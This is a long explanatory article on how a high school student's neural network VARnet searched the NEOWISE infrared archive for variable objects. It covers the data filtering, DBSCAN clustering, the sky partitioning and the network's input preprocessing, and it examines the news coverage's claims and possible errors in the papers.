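# The NEOWISE search that found 1.5 million new candidate variable objects: method, results and the "missed by NASA" claim

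## The student, the telescope and the objects that change brightness

In March 2026 several news sites reported that Matthew Paz, a high school student from Pasadena, California, had found 1.5 million unknown objects in space. The objects are stars, galaxies and other sources whose brightness appears to change. The data come from NEOWISE, the asteroid-hunting phase of a NASA infrared space telescope called WISE (Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer). Jalopnik's *Teen Discovers 1.5 Million Unidentified Space Objects Based On NASA Data* put the size of the archive at 200 billion entries. Reid (2026), in *Pasadena high school student discovered 1,500,000 unknown objects in space*, credited an AI algorithm that Paz created. The claim that NASA missed the objects comes from the headline of BGR's *This High Schooler Found 1.5 Million Unknown Space Objects That NASA Missed*.

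The story is based on two scientific papers. *A Sub-Millisecond Fourier and Wavelet Based Model to Extract Variable Candidates* (Paz, 2024) describes VARnet, a neural network that labels an object as steady or as one of a few kinds of variable. *VarWISE* (Paz, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) applies VARnet to nearly the whole sky and presents a catalog of 1,918,082 candidates, about 1.57 million of which were not previously recorded as variables in SIMBAD, a reference database of astronomical objects. A candidate is a source that the software reports as variable, and in most cases nobody has examined it individually yet. It may be a star that astronomers have known about for decades without noticing that its brightness changes.

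### How the project began

Paz's mother took him to public astronomy lectures at Caltech, in Pasadena, when he was in grade school. According to Caltech's *Exploring Space with AI* (2025), he came to campus in the summer of 2022 for the Planet Finder Academy, a program in astronomy and related computer science under the astronomer Andrew Howard. In 2023 he signed up for the six-week Summer Research Connection, which pairs local high school students with mentors in campus laboratories. His mentor was Davy Kirkpatrick, a senior scientist at IPAC, the Caltech center that processes and archives the NEOWISE data.

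The search began in the summer of 2023, but many accounts confuse that summer with the previous one. Jalopnik, NDTV's *US Student Discovers 1.5 Million New Space Objects. Scientists Are Bewildered* and Smithsonian Magazine's *High School Student Discovers 1.5 Million Potential New Astronomical Objects* all date the start of the NEOWISE work to the 2022 academy. Caltech's own chronology is more credible because it separates the programs and names a different leader for each. Steward Observatory's *Steward PhD Alum Mentors Teen Who Wins $250K for Using AI* (2025) gives the same sequence and includes a photograph of Paz presenting the initial work at a seminar in 2023.

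Both papers give the student's name as "Matthew Paz", while the prize organizers and most journalists write "Matteo". Caltech uses "Matteo (Matthew) Paz", which confirms that both names refer to the same person.

The NEOWISE archive was approaching 200 billion rows, one for each time the telescope had detected a point of light. For the summer, Kirkpatrick proposed to "take a little piece of the sky" and search the data from it by hand for variable stars. A few good finds would show other astronomers what the rest of the archive might hold. Kirkpatrick later told Business Insider, in a message quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that nobody had tried to use the entire table to identify and classify all the significant variability in it.

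Paz set out to write a program that could go through the whole archive, so that he would not have to search by hand. He had taken a school elective that combined coding, theoretical computer science and formal mathematics, and he was already studying undergraduate mathematics through a district program. On the first day he told Kirkpatrick that he was thinking of writing a paper, a large goal for six weeks, and Kirkpatrick took the idea seriously. By the end of the six weeks Paz had begun a draft of the model that showed some promise. Kirkpatrick taught him the astronomy he needed and put him in touch with four Caltech astronomers, Shoubaneh Hemmati, Daniel Masters, Ashish Mahabal and Matthew Graham, who knew machine learning or the study of changing objects.

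Finishing the work took much longer than the summer. *The Astronomical Journal* received the VARnet paper, with Paz as its only author, on 12 April 2024, accepted it that September after a revision, and published it on 7 November. Paz and Kirkpatrick worked together again in 2024. Paz was now mentoring other high school students, and he refined the model until it could process all the raw NEOWISE data. While still at school, he took his first paying job, as an IPAC employee working for Kirkpatrick.

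On 11 March 2025 Paz, then 18, won the $250,000 first prize in the Regeneron Science Talent Search, a national competition for high school seniors. Society for Science, which runs the competition, already gives the totals of 1.9 million variables and 1.5 million new discoveries on its project page, *Matteo Paz*, so the 1.5 million figure was a year old when the March 2026 stories repeated it. According to the same page, Paz did the project as a staff researcher with NASA funding. Caltech expected the full catalog to appear in 2025, but the paper presenting it is dated 2026. Anyone can now search the catalog at the NASA/IPAC Infrared Science Archive (IRSA), whose *VarWISE* page lists the same 1,918,082 objects.

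### An infrared telescope with two careers

NASA launched WISE on 14 December 2009. The spacecraft carried a 40-centimeter telescope that recorded infrared light, which has longer wavelengths than the eye can detect. It observed in four bands, called W1 to W4, at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometers. According to UCLA, the original mission was to survey the whole sky in the infrared, search for the brightest galaxies in the universe and find interesting targets for the James Webb Space Telescope, rather than to hunt asteroids.

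A block of solid hydrogen kept the instruments at about 17 degrees above absolute zero. The two longer-wavelength bands needed this cooling because a warmer telescope's own heat would hide faint sources at those wavelengths. The hydrogen had run out by late 2010. W1 and W2 need no coolant, so the telescope kept surveying in those bands for about four months, until its operators put it into hibernation in February 2011.

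NASA reactivated the spacecraft in 2013 to find and measure asteroids and comets that come near the Earth. Under the name NEOWISE, with "NEO" for near-Earth object, it resumed observing that December. It continued until 31 July 2024, far beyond the ten months NASA had planned for the original mission. By then strong solar activity was making its orbit decay faster, and the spacecraft had no propulsion to raise it again. It fell into the atmosphere on 2 November 2024.

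Infrared telescopes are well suited to finding asteroids because asteroids warmed by sunlight emit infrared light. This includes dark asteroids, which reflect so little sunlight that a visible-light telescope can easily miss them. Roughly a third of near-Earth asteroids are as dark as printer toner, according to Amy Mainzer, who led NEOWISE.

Along with any asteroids, each exposure recorded every star and galaxy in the frame that was bright enough to register. Software at IPAC measured the position and brightness of each point of light and stored the result as one row in a table. During the original mission, WISE took a picture about every 11 seconds. If NEOWISE kept up that pace, it took some 30 million exposures in ten and a half years, and the table's 200 billion rows work out to roughly 6,500 detections per exposure. Asteroid hunters look for the few points that move from one exposure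 to the next. The measurements of the points that stay put formed a ten-year record of the brightness of the infrared sky, and Paz searched this by-product of the asteroid hunt.

### Twelve exposures, then six months of nothing

The timing of the telescope's observations affects how well such a record can reveal a changing star. WISE circled the Earth about every 95 minutes, passing near both poles and following the line between day and night. Its telescope faced away from the Earth, so on each orbit it swept a full circle around the sky, at right angles to the direction of the Sun. As the Earth moved around the Sun, this circle turned by about one degree a day, covering the entire sky in six months.

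The telescope makes about fifteen orbits for each degree of that turning, so each circle it scans is about 4 arcminutes from the last (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). A single exposure is 47 arcminutes wide. A star near the ecliptic, the plane of the Earth's orbit, therefore stays in the frame for about a dozen orbits in a row, then drops out of view for half a year.

Each such visit is called an epoch. Paz gives 12 to 16 detections per epoch for the vast majority of sources. According to Paz and colleagues, the archive holds about 21 epochs for each patch of sky, each typically with 12 or more exposures taken within a few days. A source bright enough to be detected every time would have roughly 250 to 340 readings. These readings are very unevenly spread over time. Even if each epoch lasted three full days, the 21 epochs would cover only 63 days out of nearly 3,900.

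Epochs grow longer and the gaps between them shrink toward the ecliptic poles, the two points on the sky farthest from the ecliptic, because all the scanning circles overlap near these points. Right beside the poles the gaps disappear, and one source can have up to about 30,000 detections. To illustrate the difference, Paz took a variable star near the south ecliptic pole, MSX LMC 1689, and simulated how NEOWISE would have recorded it if it were on the ecliptic.

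NEOWISE's observing schedule makes some variable objects easier to detect than others. If a star brightens and fades every half day, exposures taken an orbit or two apart catch it at different points in its cycle, and after 21 epochs they have probably covered the whole cycle. A week-long flare that falls between epochs goes unrecorded. According to Caltech, Paz and Kirkpatrick learned early on that NEOWISE could not systematically detect and classify many objects that flashed once quickly or changed gradually over a long time.

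One of Paz's early test detections shows how easily NEOWISE could miss a short event. In June 2023 the galaxy LEDA 358365 brightened during a single visit by the telescope, and by the next visit it was back to normal. Paz matched the event to AT 2023lkp, an outburst already listed in a catalog of such events, and concluded from its duration and its location in a galaxy that it was a supernova, an exploding star. If the star had exploded just after the telescope moved on, NEOWISE might have recorded nothing.

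### Measuring a change in brightness

Astronomers usually state brightness as a magnitude. The scale runs backwards, with smaller numbers for brighter objects, and it is logarithmic: a difference of 5 magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.5. The NEOWISE table stores magnitudes. For analysis Paz converts them to flux, the amount of light energy that arrives, on an ordinary linear scale. For the W1 band his formula is

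F = 309.25 × 10^(−W1/2.5)

where W1 is the magnitude and F is the flux in janskys, a unit that astronomers use for faint signals. An object of magnitude 0 has a flux of 309.25 janskys. VarWISE covers objects between magnitudes 7.5 and 16, which the formula turns into fluxes of about 0.31 and 0.00012 janskys, so the brightest objects in the catalog deliver some 2,500 times as much light as the faintest.

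A light curve is a plot of one object's flux or magnitude against time. Even a perfectly steady star's light curve is not flat, because every measurement has an error. The signal-to-noise ratio is the measured signal divided by its uncertainty, so at a ratio of 20, each reading is uncertain by 5 percent. A star that dims by a tenth of a magnitude loses about 9 percent of its flux. That is less than twice the uncertainty, so a single low reading of this size could easily be chance, but thirty low readings that recur at regular intervals would be hard to explain that way. Much of the work in a search like this one is distinguishing real changes from the scatter that any faint source shows.

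If the telescope's sensitivity had drifted over the years, objects could have falsely appeared to change brightness, but NEOWISE was very steady. Paz and colleagues cite calibration data in which the zero point of the W1 band, the reference level for its magnitudes, varied by far less than 0.01 magnitude over the entire mission. This stability is one advantage of observing from space and one reason the search relies mainly on W1, which is also the more sensitive of NEOWISE's two bands.

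### Why stars and galaxies vary

Paz and colleagues sort their candidates into nine types, which belong to six broad families.

| Kind of object | Why its brightness changes | Typical NEOWISE light curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pulsating star | The star swells and shrinks, often in a regular cycle | Readings jump about over the whole range from faint to bright |
| Eclipsing binary | Two stars orbit each other and take turns blocking each other's light | Mostly steady, with scattered faint readings from the eclipses; stars that almost touch vary all the time |
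| Young star | Gas and dust still surround the star and fall onto it | Large changes throughout, often with reddened light |
| Active galactic nucleus | Matter falls unevenly toward the giant black hole at a galaxy's center | Irregular changes over months and years |
| Nova or similar outburst | Typically, gas collected from a companion star ignites on a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star | A sudden rise at one moment, then a fast or slow fade |
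| Supernova | A star explodes | A similar rise and fade at the position of a known galaxy |

Finding these objects matters because astronomers use some of them to measure stars and distances. Eclipsing binaries let astronomers measure the masses and radii of stars directly. Astronomers can also use the period of a Cepheid, a type of pulsating star, to work out how much light it gives off, then compare that with how bright it looks to calculate its distance. Edwin Hubble used this method in the 1920s to show that the Milky Way is one galaxy among many. In 1998, astronomers using one type of supernova as a distance marker found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

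The other pulsating types are RR Lyrae stars, which have short periods, and long-period variables, which change slowly and by large amounts. Many long-period variables don't follow a strict cycle.

Paz's first test runs turned up several members of these families. They detected V1403 Orionis, a known eclipsing binary, with a confidence above 0.99 and a period of about 4.63 days. A source in the southern sky, absent from every catalog Paz checked, looked like another eclipsing binary, with a period near 5.88 days. A third object, 2MASS J01542169-5944445, shows that a "new" variable can be a known star. An earlier survey called GALAH had listed it as a star with peculiar chemistry, but nobody had listed it as a variable. Paz found sharp dips in its light every 5.81 days and suggested that a dim companion, perhaps a white dwarf, passes in front of it, but he left this to be confirmed or refuted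 with further data.

Telling the families apart can take judgment. The galaxy LEDA 340305 brightened to a peak in May 2016 and then faded roughly as a supernova does. But it had brightened too slowly for a supernova, and Paz attributed the event to an active galactic nucleus. The galaxy's long, irregular spiral arms suggested to him a past collision that could have driven fresh matter toward the black hole.

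### Seeing through dust

Other telescopes, including the European satellite Gaia and the Zwicky Transient Facility in California, have searched the sky for variables with far more frequent observations. They work in visible light or just beyond it, where dust is a serious obstacle because interstellar grains absorb and scatter short wavelengths much more strongly than long ones. Light at 3.4 and 4.6 micrometers passes through clouds that are nearly opaque in visible light.

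Dust hides variable objects in two ways. Some are surrounded by dust they have made or gathered, as young stars are inside the clouds that formed them. Others lie behind the dust that fills the plane of the Milky Way, a band so hard to see through that astronomers who study distant galaxies call it the Zone of Avoidance. Dust close to a star absorbs its light, warms up and emits the energy as infrared light, so a young star that is faint or invisible to an optical telescope can be bright in NEOWISE images. Paz and colleagues show six newly found candidates of this kind, all much brighter in the NEOWISE images than in those from 2MASS, an older survey at shorter infrared wavelengths.

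NEOWISE's images are coarse, with a resolution of about 6 arcseconds. This is most limiting where the dust is thickest, in the plane of the Milky Way and especially toward its center, because stars there are so crowded that the telescope often blurs several of them into one point of light.

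## Cleaning the archive and grouping detections into objects

Building a light curve requires every reading of one star, but the NEOWISE archive isn't arranged by star. Its single-exposure table has one row for each detection, and IPAC counts 199,762,421,143 of them. According to IPAC's *Format and Column Descriptions*, each row has its own number, which combines the scan, the exposure and the source's place in the list for that exposure, so a star gets a new number each time the telescope detects it. If NEOWISE detected a star 250 times, its light curve is spread across 250 rows, and the row numbers don't show that they belong to the same star.

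Many rows don't belong to any star or galaxy. IPAC's software recorded everything whose combined signal in the two bands was more than three times the noise, a threshold low enough to catch most real sources but also to let in a lot of noise. The table also contains charged particle hits on the detector, satellite trails, faulty pixels and stray reflections of bright stars. According to IPAC's *Completeness and Reliability*, about 68 percent of the rows lie within 3 arcseconds of a source in AllWISE, a catalog of 747 million objects from WISE's observations in 2010 and early 2011. The other 32 percent amounts to some 63 billion rows, most of which are probably spurious. The exceptions include fast-moving stars, sources that have brightened since 2011, and asteroids. IPAC puts the confirmed detections of asteroids and other solar system objects at about 1.63 million, less than a thousandth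 of one percent of the table.

### Why the team built its own list of objects

For each row, the table lists the nearest AllWISE source within 3 arcseconds, if there is one. A shortcut would be to group the rows that share an AllWISE source, giving a rough light curve for each cataloged object. But IPAC warns that the entry is "an association, not an identification", because unrelated sources can line up by chance.

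Paz and colleagues considered matching the detections to AllWISE or unWISE, a similar catalog, with a search radius of 2 to 5 arcseconds. They decided against it because both catalogs come from stacked exposures, which don't always show the same sources as single ones. Two stars close together may be separate in the stacked image but blurred into one point in the single exposures. Each detection of that point would then be matched to whichever cataloged star was nearer, splitting one light curve into two incomplete ones.

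An outburst causes the opposite problem. If a star was too faint for AllWISE in 2010 and erupted in 2018, the catalog has no entry for it, and a search for variable objects based on the catalog would leave out all of its detections.

The team built its list of objects from the single-exposure table alone. Stacking the dozen exposures from one visit would have reduced the noise, but it would also have averaged away the changes of a star that brightens and fades within half a day.

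### What the filters remove

Paz and colleagues apply three filters before grouping the detections. The most important keeps a row only if its signal-to-noise ratio is at least 4 in W1 or W2. At that limit, the brightness is uncertain by 25 percent. The filter removes a large share of the false detections, particularly those from nebulosity, the glowing gas and dust around some stars.

It can also remove the faint part of a real light curve. Suppose a star normally has a ratio of 6 in W1, and an eclipse blocks 40 percent of its light. The ratio then falls to about 3.6. Unless W2 passes the test, those rows are removed, and the star looks steady with a few readings missing. If a star is usually below the limit and sometimes flares above it, only its bright readings remain.

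The second filter removes every row with an artifact flag. IPAC's software sets these flags for detections near a bright star's diffraction spikes (rays created by the telescope's optics), its halo of scattered light, its reflections, or its afterimage on the detector. A capital letter means the detection may be nothing but the artifact, while a lower-case letter means the source is probably real but its measurement may be contaminated. Because the filter removes both kinds, a real variable star close to a much brighter one can lose many of its readings. Paz and colleagues still found significant artifacts after this filter, and IPAC's *Cautionary Notes* says that flagging of glints, caused by bright stars just outside the frame, worked less well for NEOWISE than for the original mission.

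Third, the team leaves out small regions around the ecliptic poles, roughly 0.065 percent of the sky, because the data there are so dense that they require different computing methods. This excludes some of the best light curves in the archive, the ones without six-month gaps. Paz and colleagues suggest a separate study of these regions.

Three more filters come after the grouping and before the search for variability. One discards readings from poor exposures, most of them streaked because the spacecraft moved. It removes about as many readings from steady stars as from variable ones, so it should do little to hide variability. Paz and colleagues give the condition as a quality score above 0. This must be the condition for keeping a reading, because IPAC's scores run from 0 for the worst exposures to 10 for the best. Their sentence, however, reads as if readings that meet the condition are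 discarded.

The next filter tests the shape of each source. IPAC's software measures brightness by fitting a model of a blurred point of light to the pixels. The quality of the fit is the reduced chi-squared,

χ² = (1/ν) × Σ (dᵢ − mᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where dᵢ is the measured value of a pixel, mᵢ is the model's value, σᵢ is the uncertainty, and ν is the number of pixels minus the number of quantities fitted. A good fit gives a value near 1. The team discards readings above 10 in W1, a lenient limit, since IPAC already regards values above 2 as a sign that the model does not suit the source.

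Some real sources fail this test because they are not single points. IPAC lists galaxies, compact nebulae, comets and groups of stars that the software did not separate properly. A galaxy that looks large in the images could lose readings even if the black hole at its center is varying strongly. An ordinary star can also fail in a single exposure if a cosmic ray hits the detector at its position, and the filter should remove that reading.

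### The 4-sigma cut

The last filter removes any W1 reading more than 4 standard deviations from the object's mean. It is meant for extreme outliers, but these can include a nova at its peak. Paz and colleagues defend the cut by noting that, in their data, real outbursts that peak above the limit also appear at raised brightness below it over several epochs. The search can therefore still find these outbursts after the filter removes their peaks.

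This defense works well for slow outbursts. It is weaker for short ones, as a simple case shows. Take an object that is steady except for a fraction f of its readings, all of them brighter by the same large amount. The outburst raises the standard deviation as well as the mean, and if it is much larger than the measurement noise, the bright readings lie

√((1 − f) / f)

standard deviations from the mean. This exceeds 4 only if f is less than 1/17, or about 6 percent. The team used ten years of data, with about 20 visits to most of the sky, so a single visit supplies about 5 percent of the readings. An outburst confined to one visit would lie 4.4 standard deviations out, and the cut would delete all of it. If the outburst stayed equally bright for two visits, the figure would be 3, and every reading would survive.

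An outburst disappears entirely in this way only if it is at least about 11 times as large as the measurement noise. Smaller outbursts are at least partly kept because noise makes up more of the standard deviation. The supernova that Paz found in LEDA 358365 was bright during only one visit, and such events are the most likely to be removed.

The cut poses a similar risk to faint readings taken during eclipses, which the team's defense does not address. If a star spends less than about 6 percent of its time in eclipse, and the eclipses are deep compared with the noise, the cut can remove the faintest readings. Some of the shallower readings from the start and end of each eclipse should remain.

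### Grouping detections with DBSCAN

The detections of one star form a small cloud on a map of the sky because noise shifts each measured position slightly, typically by less than 1 arcsecond. The clouds don't drift over the years because IPAC ties all positions to bright stars from the 2MASS survey and corrects for those stars' own motion.

Paz and colleagues turn the clouds into objects with DBSCAN, a general method from 1996 for finding dense groups of points. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points, which the team sets at 0.85 arcseconds and 12 detections. The procedure is as follows:

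1. Pick a detection that the program has not yet examined, and count the detections within 0.85 arcseconds of it, including itself.
2. If there are at least 12, the detection is a core point. Start a new cluster with it and all its neighbors.
3. Count the neighbors of each new member. If a member also has at least 12, it is another core point, so add its neighbors to the cluster as well.
4. If a member has fewer than 12, it is a border point. It belongs to the cluster, but its neighbors do not join through it.
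5. When the cluster stops growing, return to the first step. Detections that end up in no cluster are noise points.

A small example is easier to follow with a minimum of 4 instead of 12. Seven detections, A to G, lie along a line:

| Detection | Position (arcseconds) | Detections within 0.85 arcseconds | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | A, B, C | Border |
| B | 0.3 | A, B, C, D | Core |
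| C | 0.5 | A, B, C, D | Core |
| D | 0.9 | B, C, D, E | Core |
| E | 1.6 | D, E, F | Border |
| F | 2.3 | E, F | Noise |
| G | 4.0 | G | Noise |

B, C and D are core points and lie within reach of one another, so they form a single cluster. A and E each have only three detections in range, but both are close to a core point, so they join as border points. F is close to E but is left out, because E is only a border point. The cluster is 1.6 arcseconds long, nearly twice the radius, because DBSCAN links points in a chain. This lets it group clouds of detections that are not round.

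Both settings come from how NEOWISE worked. Paz estimated from the errors in the position measurements that detections of the same source should lie within 0.85 arcseconds of each other. This is far smaller than the telescope's 6-arcsecond blur because software can locate the center of a blurred spot to within a small fraction of its width. The minimum of 12 is based on the 12 to 16 detections in a typical epoch. With this minimum, most detections from a single visit count as core points, so even a star bright enough to see during only one visit can form a cluster if nearly every exposure recorded it.

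Random noise is very unlikely to meet these conditions. If the roughly 63 billion probably spurious rows were spread evenly over the sky, a circle with a radius of 0.85 arcseconds would contain about a quarter of a detection on average, and twelve would almost never fall in one circle by chance. But nebulae and the surroundings of bright stars repeatedly produce false detections in the same places, where they can become dense enough to look like an object.

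DBSCAN also did better here than its two main alternatives, HDBSCAN and OPTICS. Both can find clusters of many different densities, which helps when real clusters vary in density. HDBSCAN has no fixed radius, and OPTICS uses one mainly to save time. Paz argues that a strict definition of a cluster suits NEOWISE data better because the same process always scatters the positions. In his tests, even after he tuned them, the other two methods either formed clusters from dense patches of nebulosity and noise or left out real border points that DBSCAN kept.

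Paz and colleagues compare the three methods' clusters on maps of a small field in the Rho Ophiuchi cloud complex, a star-forming region where nebulosity and bright stars cause many false detections. They give no error rates, so the evidence for DBSCAN's advantage is visual. The argument from a fixed measurement process is stronger, but it applies best to isolated stars, because blending in crowded fields makes the positions less regular.

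### Dividing the sky into cells

The simplest way to find neighbors is to measure the distance between every pair of detections, but 189 billion rows would produce about 18 sextillion pairs (18 followed by 21 zeros). Programs can avoid most of these comparisons by sorting the points by position first, but the data would still be far too large for a computer's memory. In Paz's 2024 trial, clustering the 62,841,525 rows from 25 square degrees in Orion took 287 seconds on a 32-core computer, and he concluded that the full sky would have to be processed in parts.

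For the full run, the team used a system called HEALPix, which divides a sphere into cells of equal area. It starts with 12 cells and splits each into four at every further level, so level k has 12 × 4ᵏ cells. IRSA, the archive that hosts the table, already supplies it in the 12,288 cells of level 5. Each covers 3.36 square degrees, about 16 times the area of the full Moon. The amount of data in a cell ranges from 1.4 to 108 gigabytes because some parts of the sky have many more stars, or many more exposures, than others. (The regions left out at the poles are nine of these cells. Nine cells make up 0.073 percent of the sky, slightly more than the 0.065 percent the team gives.)

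Some cells were still too large, so the program split them further, to level 6, 7 or 8, depending on how dense the data were. Splitting to level 8 divides an original cell into 64 pieces. Different processor cores can work on different pieces at the same time because a star in one piece does not affect the clusters in a distant one.

If the program used only the detections inside a piece, it would cut the cloud of a star on the edge in two, and each half might become a separate object or fall below the minimum of 12. The team therefore adds a border about 25 arcseconds wide, made of level-13 cells, around each piece. This is nearly 30 times the clustering radius, enough to include the whole cloud of any ordinary star on the edge.

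The padding could make the program count the same star twice, once in each of two neighboring pieces. To prevent this, it records a cluster only if the cluster's center lies inside the piece itself. It finds the center by treating each position as an arrow from the middle of a sphere to its surface and averaging the arrows. Averaging the sky coordinates directly would fail where they jump from 360 degrees back to 0, because two detections on either side of that line could have an average on the opposite side of the sky.

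### From 189 billion rows to 456 million clusters

The clustering took 91 hours on 308 processor cores, or 28,028 core-hours. The team used only Years 1 to 10 of the survey, which contain 188,876,840,852 rows, because the data from the partial eleventh year were not available when the project began. The "200 billion" in the news reports is the size of the complete table, which has nearly 11 billion more rows.

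Grouping these rows produced 456,124,525 clusters containing a total of 98,458,937,050 detections, or 52 percent of the rows. The clusters average about 216 detections each, close to what 20 visits of a dozen exposures would give. The search for variable objects therefore used about half of the ten-year table.

Most of the unused rows were probably noise, but not all. If the share of rows near an AllWISE source is the same in the first ten years as in the whole table, about 129 billion of the 189 billion rows lie near a known object. About 30 billion of those rows did not end up in a cluster. The filters for weak signals and artifacts must have removed many of them, and others probably came from stars too faint or too crowded for their detections to form a compact cloud.

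### The sources that are missing

AllWISE contains 747,634,026 sources, so the team's list is about 61 percent as long. AllWISE's inclusion of fainter sources can explain a gap of this size. According to the *Explanatory Supplement to the AllWISE Data Release Products*, AllWISE includes objects with a signal-to-noise ratio above 5 in the combined exposures. Combining n exposures reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so a stack of 12 can reveal sources about 3.5 times fainter than one exposure can.

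Single exposures do not consistently detect sources fainter than a W1 magnitude of about 16. IPAC tested this in a patch of sky that NEOWISE had observed about 300 times and found that a source of magnitude 15.8 appears in about nine exposures out of ten. AllWISE contains 422,263,350 sources fainter than magnitude 16, many more than the 292 million difference between the two totals.

The limit at magnitude 16 is not sharp, however. AllWISE has only about 325 million sources brighter than that, 131 million fewer than the number of clusters. The extra clusters must be fainter sources, objects that AllWISE does not list, or false groupings. Many are probably faint stars that NEOWISE detected only some of the time, since a dozen detections close together are enough to form a cluster. Their light curves will be poor, because exposures tend to record a star near the limit only when noise makes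 it look brighter.

Later stacked catalogs include even fainter sources. CatWISE2020, which uses six times as many exposures as AllWISE, has 1,890,715,640 entries and is 90 percent complete to a W1 magnitude of 17.7, according to Astro Data Lab. By that measure, it includes sources nearly six times fainter than single exposures can reliably detect. Some of these must vary too, but the VarWISE method is unlikely to find them unless they brighten considerably.

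Crowding causes the most serious losses in the plane of the Milky Way near the Galactic Center. Paz and colleagues report that single exposures fail to separate the vast majority of sources there, while the stacked images and adapted measurements behind AllWISE can separate many more. As a result, clusters and variable candidates both become sparser toward the Galactic plane. A map of the catalog could therefore give the false impression that variable stars are rare in this dusty region, where infrared observations should help most.

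Close pairs of stars can disappear in the same way anywhere on the sky. When IPAC's software processed single exposures, it did not try to split one detection into two stars, so a tight pair often has just one row per exposure. If the fitted position shifts between exposures, the pair's detections spread out, and DBSCAN may not recover the pair well. Even when the software measures both stars, their detections can overlap and be grouped into one cluster. Blending also weakens the signal of a variable star. If two equally bright stars are blended and an eclipse dims one by 20 percent, their combined light falls by only 10 percent.

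Finally, some stars move too fast for DBSCAN to group their detections into one object. Over ten years, a nearby star can shift noticeably against the background, which stretches its cloud of detections into a streak. DBSCAN can follow the streak as long as detections from successive visits lie close enough together. Paz found that it recovered most moving stars, but not the relatively fast ones. A star that moves 5 arcseconds a year shifts by 2.5 arcseconds between visits, about three times the clustering radius. Its detections would split into a separate group for each visit, and any visit with fewer than 12 usable detections would produce no cluster. Paz accepted this loss because such stars are a small minority and he was not looking for them.

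## How VARnet reads a light curve

The clustering produced 456 million light curves, most of them probably from stars that did not change visibly. Paz and colleagues used VARnet to pick out the others. The usual way to find a repeating pattern is phase folding. A program guesses a period, cuts the light curve into stretches of that length, overlays them to check whether the readings line up, then tries another period. The team did this later for the roughly two million candidates, testing 441,300 periods for each. Folding all 456 million light curves would have taken about 200 trillion trials, more than 200 times as many.

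Paz ruled out folding as a first step mainly because it was too slow. It also works less well when the readings are sparse and unevenly spaced, and it is no use for changes that do not repeat, such as a supernova or the irregular flickering of an active galactic nucleus.

VARnet processes the readings in the order the telescope took them. Readings within a visit are about 0.115 days (2.8 hours) apart, by Paz's figures, and the six-month gap between visits is about 1,500 times as long. A light curve can have anywhere from about a dozen readings to thousands, but the network must always produce a short list of numbers, one for each type of object.

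Paz's main 2024 version of VARnet sorts light curves into four types: null (no visible change), transient (a single outburst), pulsator, and transit (his name for an eclipsing binary). He also trained a version that merges pulsators and transits. The VarWISE search uses the resulting three types, and its name for the merged one is "continuous variable."

### Preparing the readings

VARnet receives the brightness, uncertainty and time of each reading. The brightness comes from W1 alone. Paz and colleagues found that objects that vary in W2 almost always vary detectably in W1 too.

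The program first converts each magnitude to a flux, F, with the W1 formula from the first section. It then calculates the three inputs:

brightness = arcsinh((F − median of F) / IQR of F)

uncertainty = arcsinh(σ / IQR of F)

time = (MJD − MJD₀) / 4000

IQR is the interquartile range, the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the star's fluxes, and σ is the uncertainty of the reading. MJD is the Modified Julian Date, a running count of days, and MJD₀ is the date of the star's first reading. Dividing by 4,000 days, slightly more than the length of the survey, puts every time between 0 and 1.

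A real measurement can serve as an example. IRSA's *Photometric Calibration* lists a quasar, the bright nucleus of a distant galaxy, with a W1 magnitude of 14.474 ± 0.035, and converts this to 0.50 ± 0.02 millijanskys (mJy). Suppose that this were one NEOWISE reading, taken 1,300 days after the first, and that the quasar's fluxes had a median of 0.450 mJy and an interquartile range of 0.040 mJy. (The date, the median and the range are invented.)

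| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to flux | 309.25 × 10^(−14.474/2.5) janskys | 0.502 mJy |
| Subtract the median | 0.502 − 0.450 | 0.052 mJy |
| Divide by the interquartile range | 0.052 / 0.040 | 1.30 |
| Compress | arcsinh(1.30) | 1.08 |
| Scale the uncertainty | arcsinh(0.0162 / 0.040) | 0.39 |
| Scale the time | 1,300 / 4,000 | 0.325 |

The network would receive this reading as 1.08, 0.39 and 0.325. The 0.0162 mJy in the fifth row is the 0.035-magnitude uncertainty converted to flux, about 3.2 percent of 0.502 mJy.

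Subtracting the median removes the star's overall brightness, which has little bearing on whether it varies. A few extreme readings hardly affect the median or the interquartile range, so one bad exposure can't distort the whole light curve. The arcsinh function (the inverse hyperbolic sine) leaves small values almost unchanged but compresses large ones, turning 0.1 into 0.0998 and 100 into 5.3. It resembles a logarithm but also accepts negative numbers, which occur because readings below the median become negative after the subtraction. Paz found that the network performed best when most values were close to the range from −1 to 1.

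Dividing by the interquartile range hides how strongly the star varies, because the middle half of the readings always spans exactly 1 afterward, whether the star is steady or doubles in brightness every night. The uncertainty channel, which holds σ divided by the same range, retains this information. Random noise alone produces an interquartile range of about 1.35σ, so if the stated uncertainties are accurate, the ratio is about 0.74 for a steady star and close to zero for a strongly varying one. In the example it is 0.40, so the quasar's readings are spread nearly twice as widely as noise would explain.

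The same division makes long outbursts look different from short ones, though the network has to classify both as transients. If an outburst 20 times as large as the noise covers a tenth of the readings, the interquartile range stays close to the noise level, and the bright readings come out at about 3.2 after compression. If the same outburst covers three tenths of the readings, the 75th percentile falls inside it, the range grows to nearly the outburst's full height, and the bright readings come out at only about 0.9.

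The formula for the uncertainty appears to mix units by mistake. Paz takes σ from the column w1sigmpro, which is in magnitudes according to IRSA's *NEOWISE Single-exposure Source Database*, but the interquartile range is in janskys. Taken literally, the formula would divide 0.035 by 0.00004 in the example and give 7.5 instead of 0.39, although Paz says he aims to keep the uncertainty on the same scale as the flux. His description of the simulated training data refers to a flux uncertainty, w1sigflux, so the program may well have used the right units. If it did not, the second channel would be much harder to compare with the first.

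### The sequence of layers

VARnet processes light curves in batches so that a graphics processor can work on thousands at once. All the curves in a batch must be the same length, so the program adds zeros to the shorter ones until they match the longest. Each added zero is indistinguishable from a perfectly precise measurement of the star's median brightness at the time of the first observation, so the network has to be trained to ignore them.

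The batch then goes through the following steps:

1. Three convolutional layers combine each reading with its neighbors.
2. A wavelet transform separates the result into a smoothed version and a record of rapid changes. The network keeps the unseparated series as well.
3. Three more convolutional layers reduce all of this to four channels.
4. The Finite-Embedding Fourier Transform measures how strongly each channel repeats at 700 different frequencies.
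5. Three further convolutional layers look for patterns across neighboring frequencies and merge the four channels.
6. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, reduce the result to one number for each type.
7. The softmax function turns these numbers into confidences that add up to 1.

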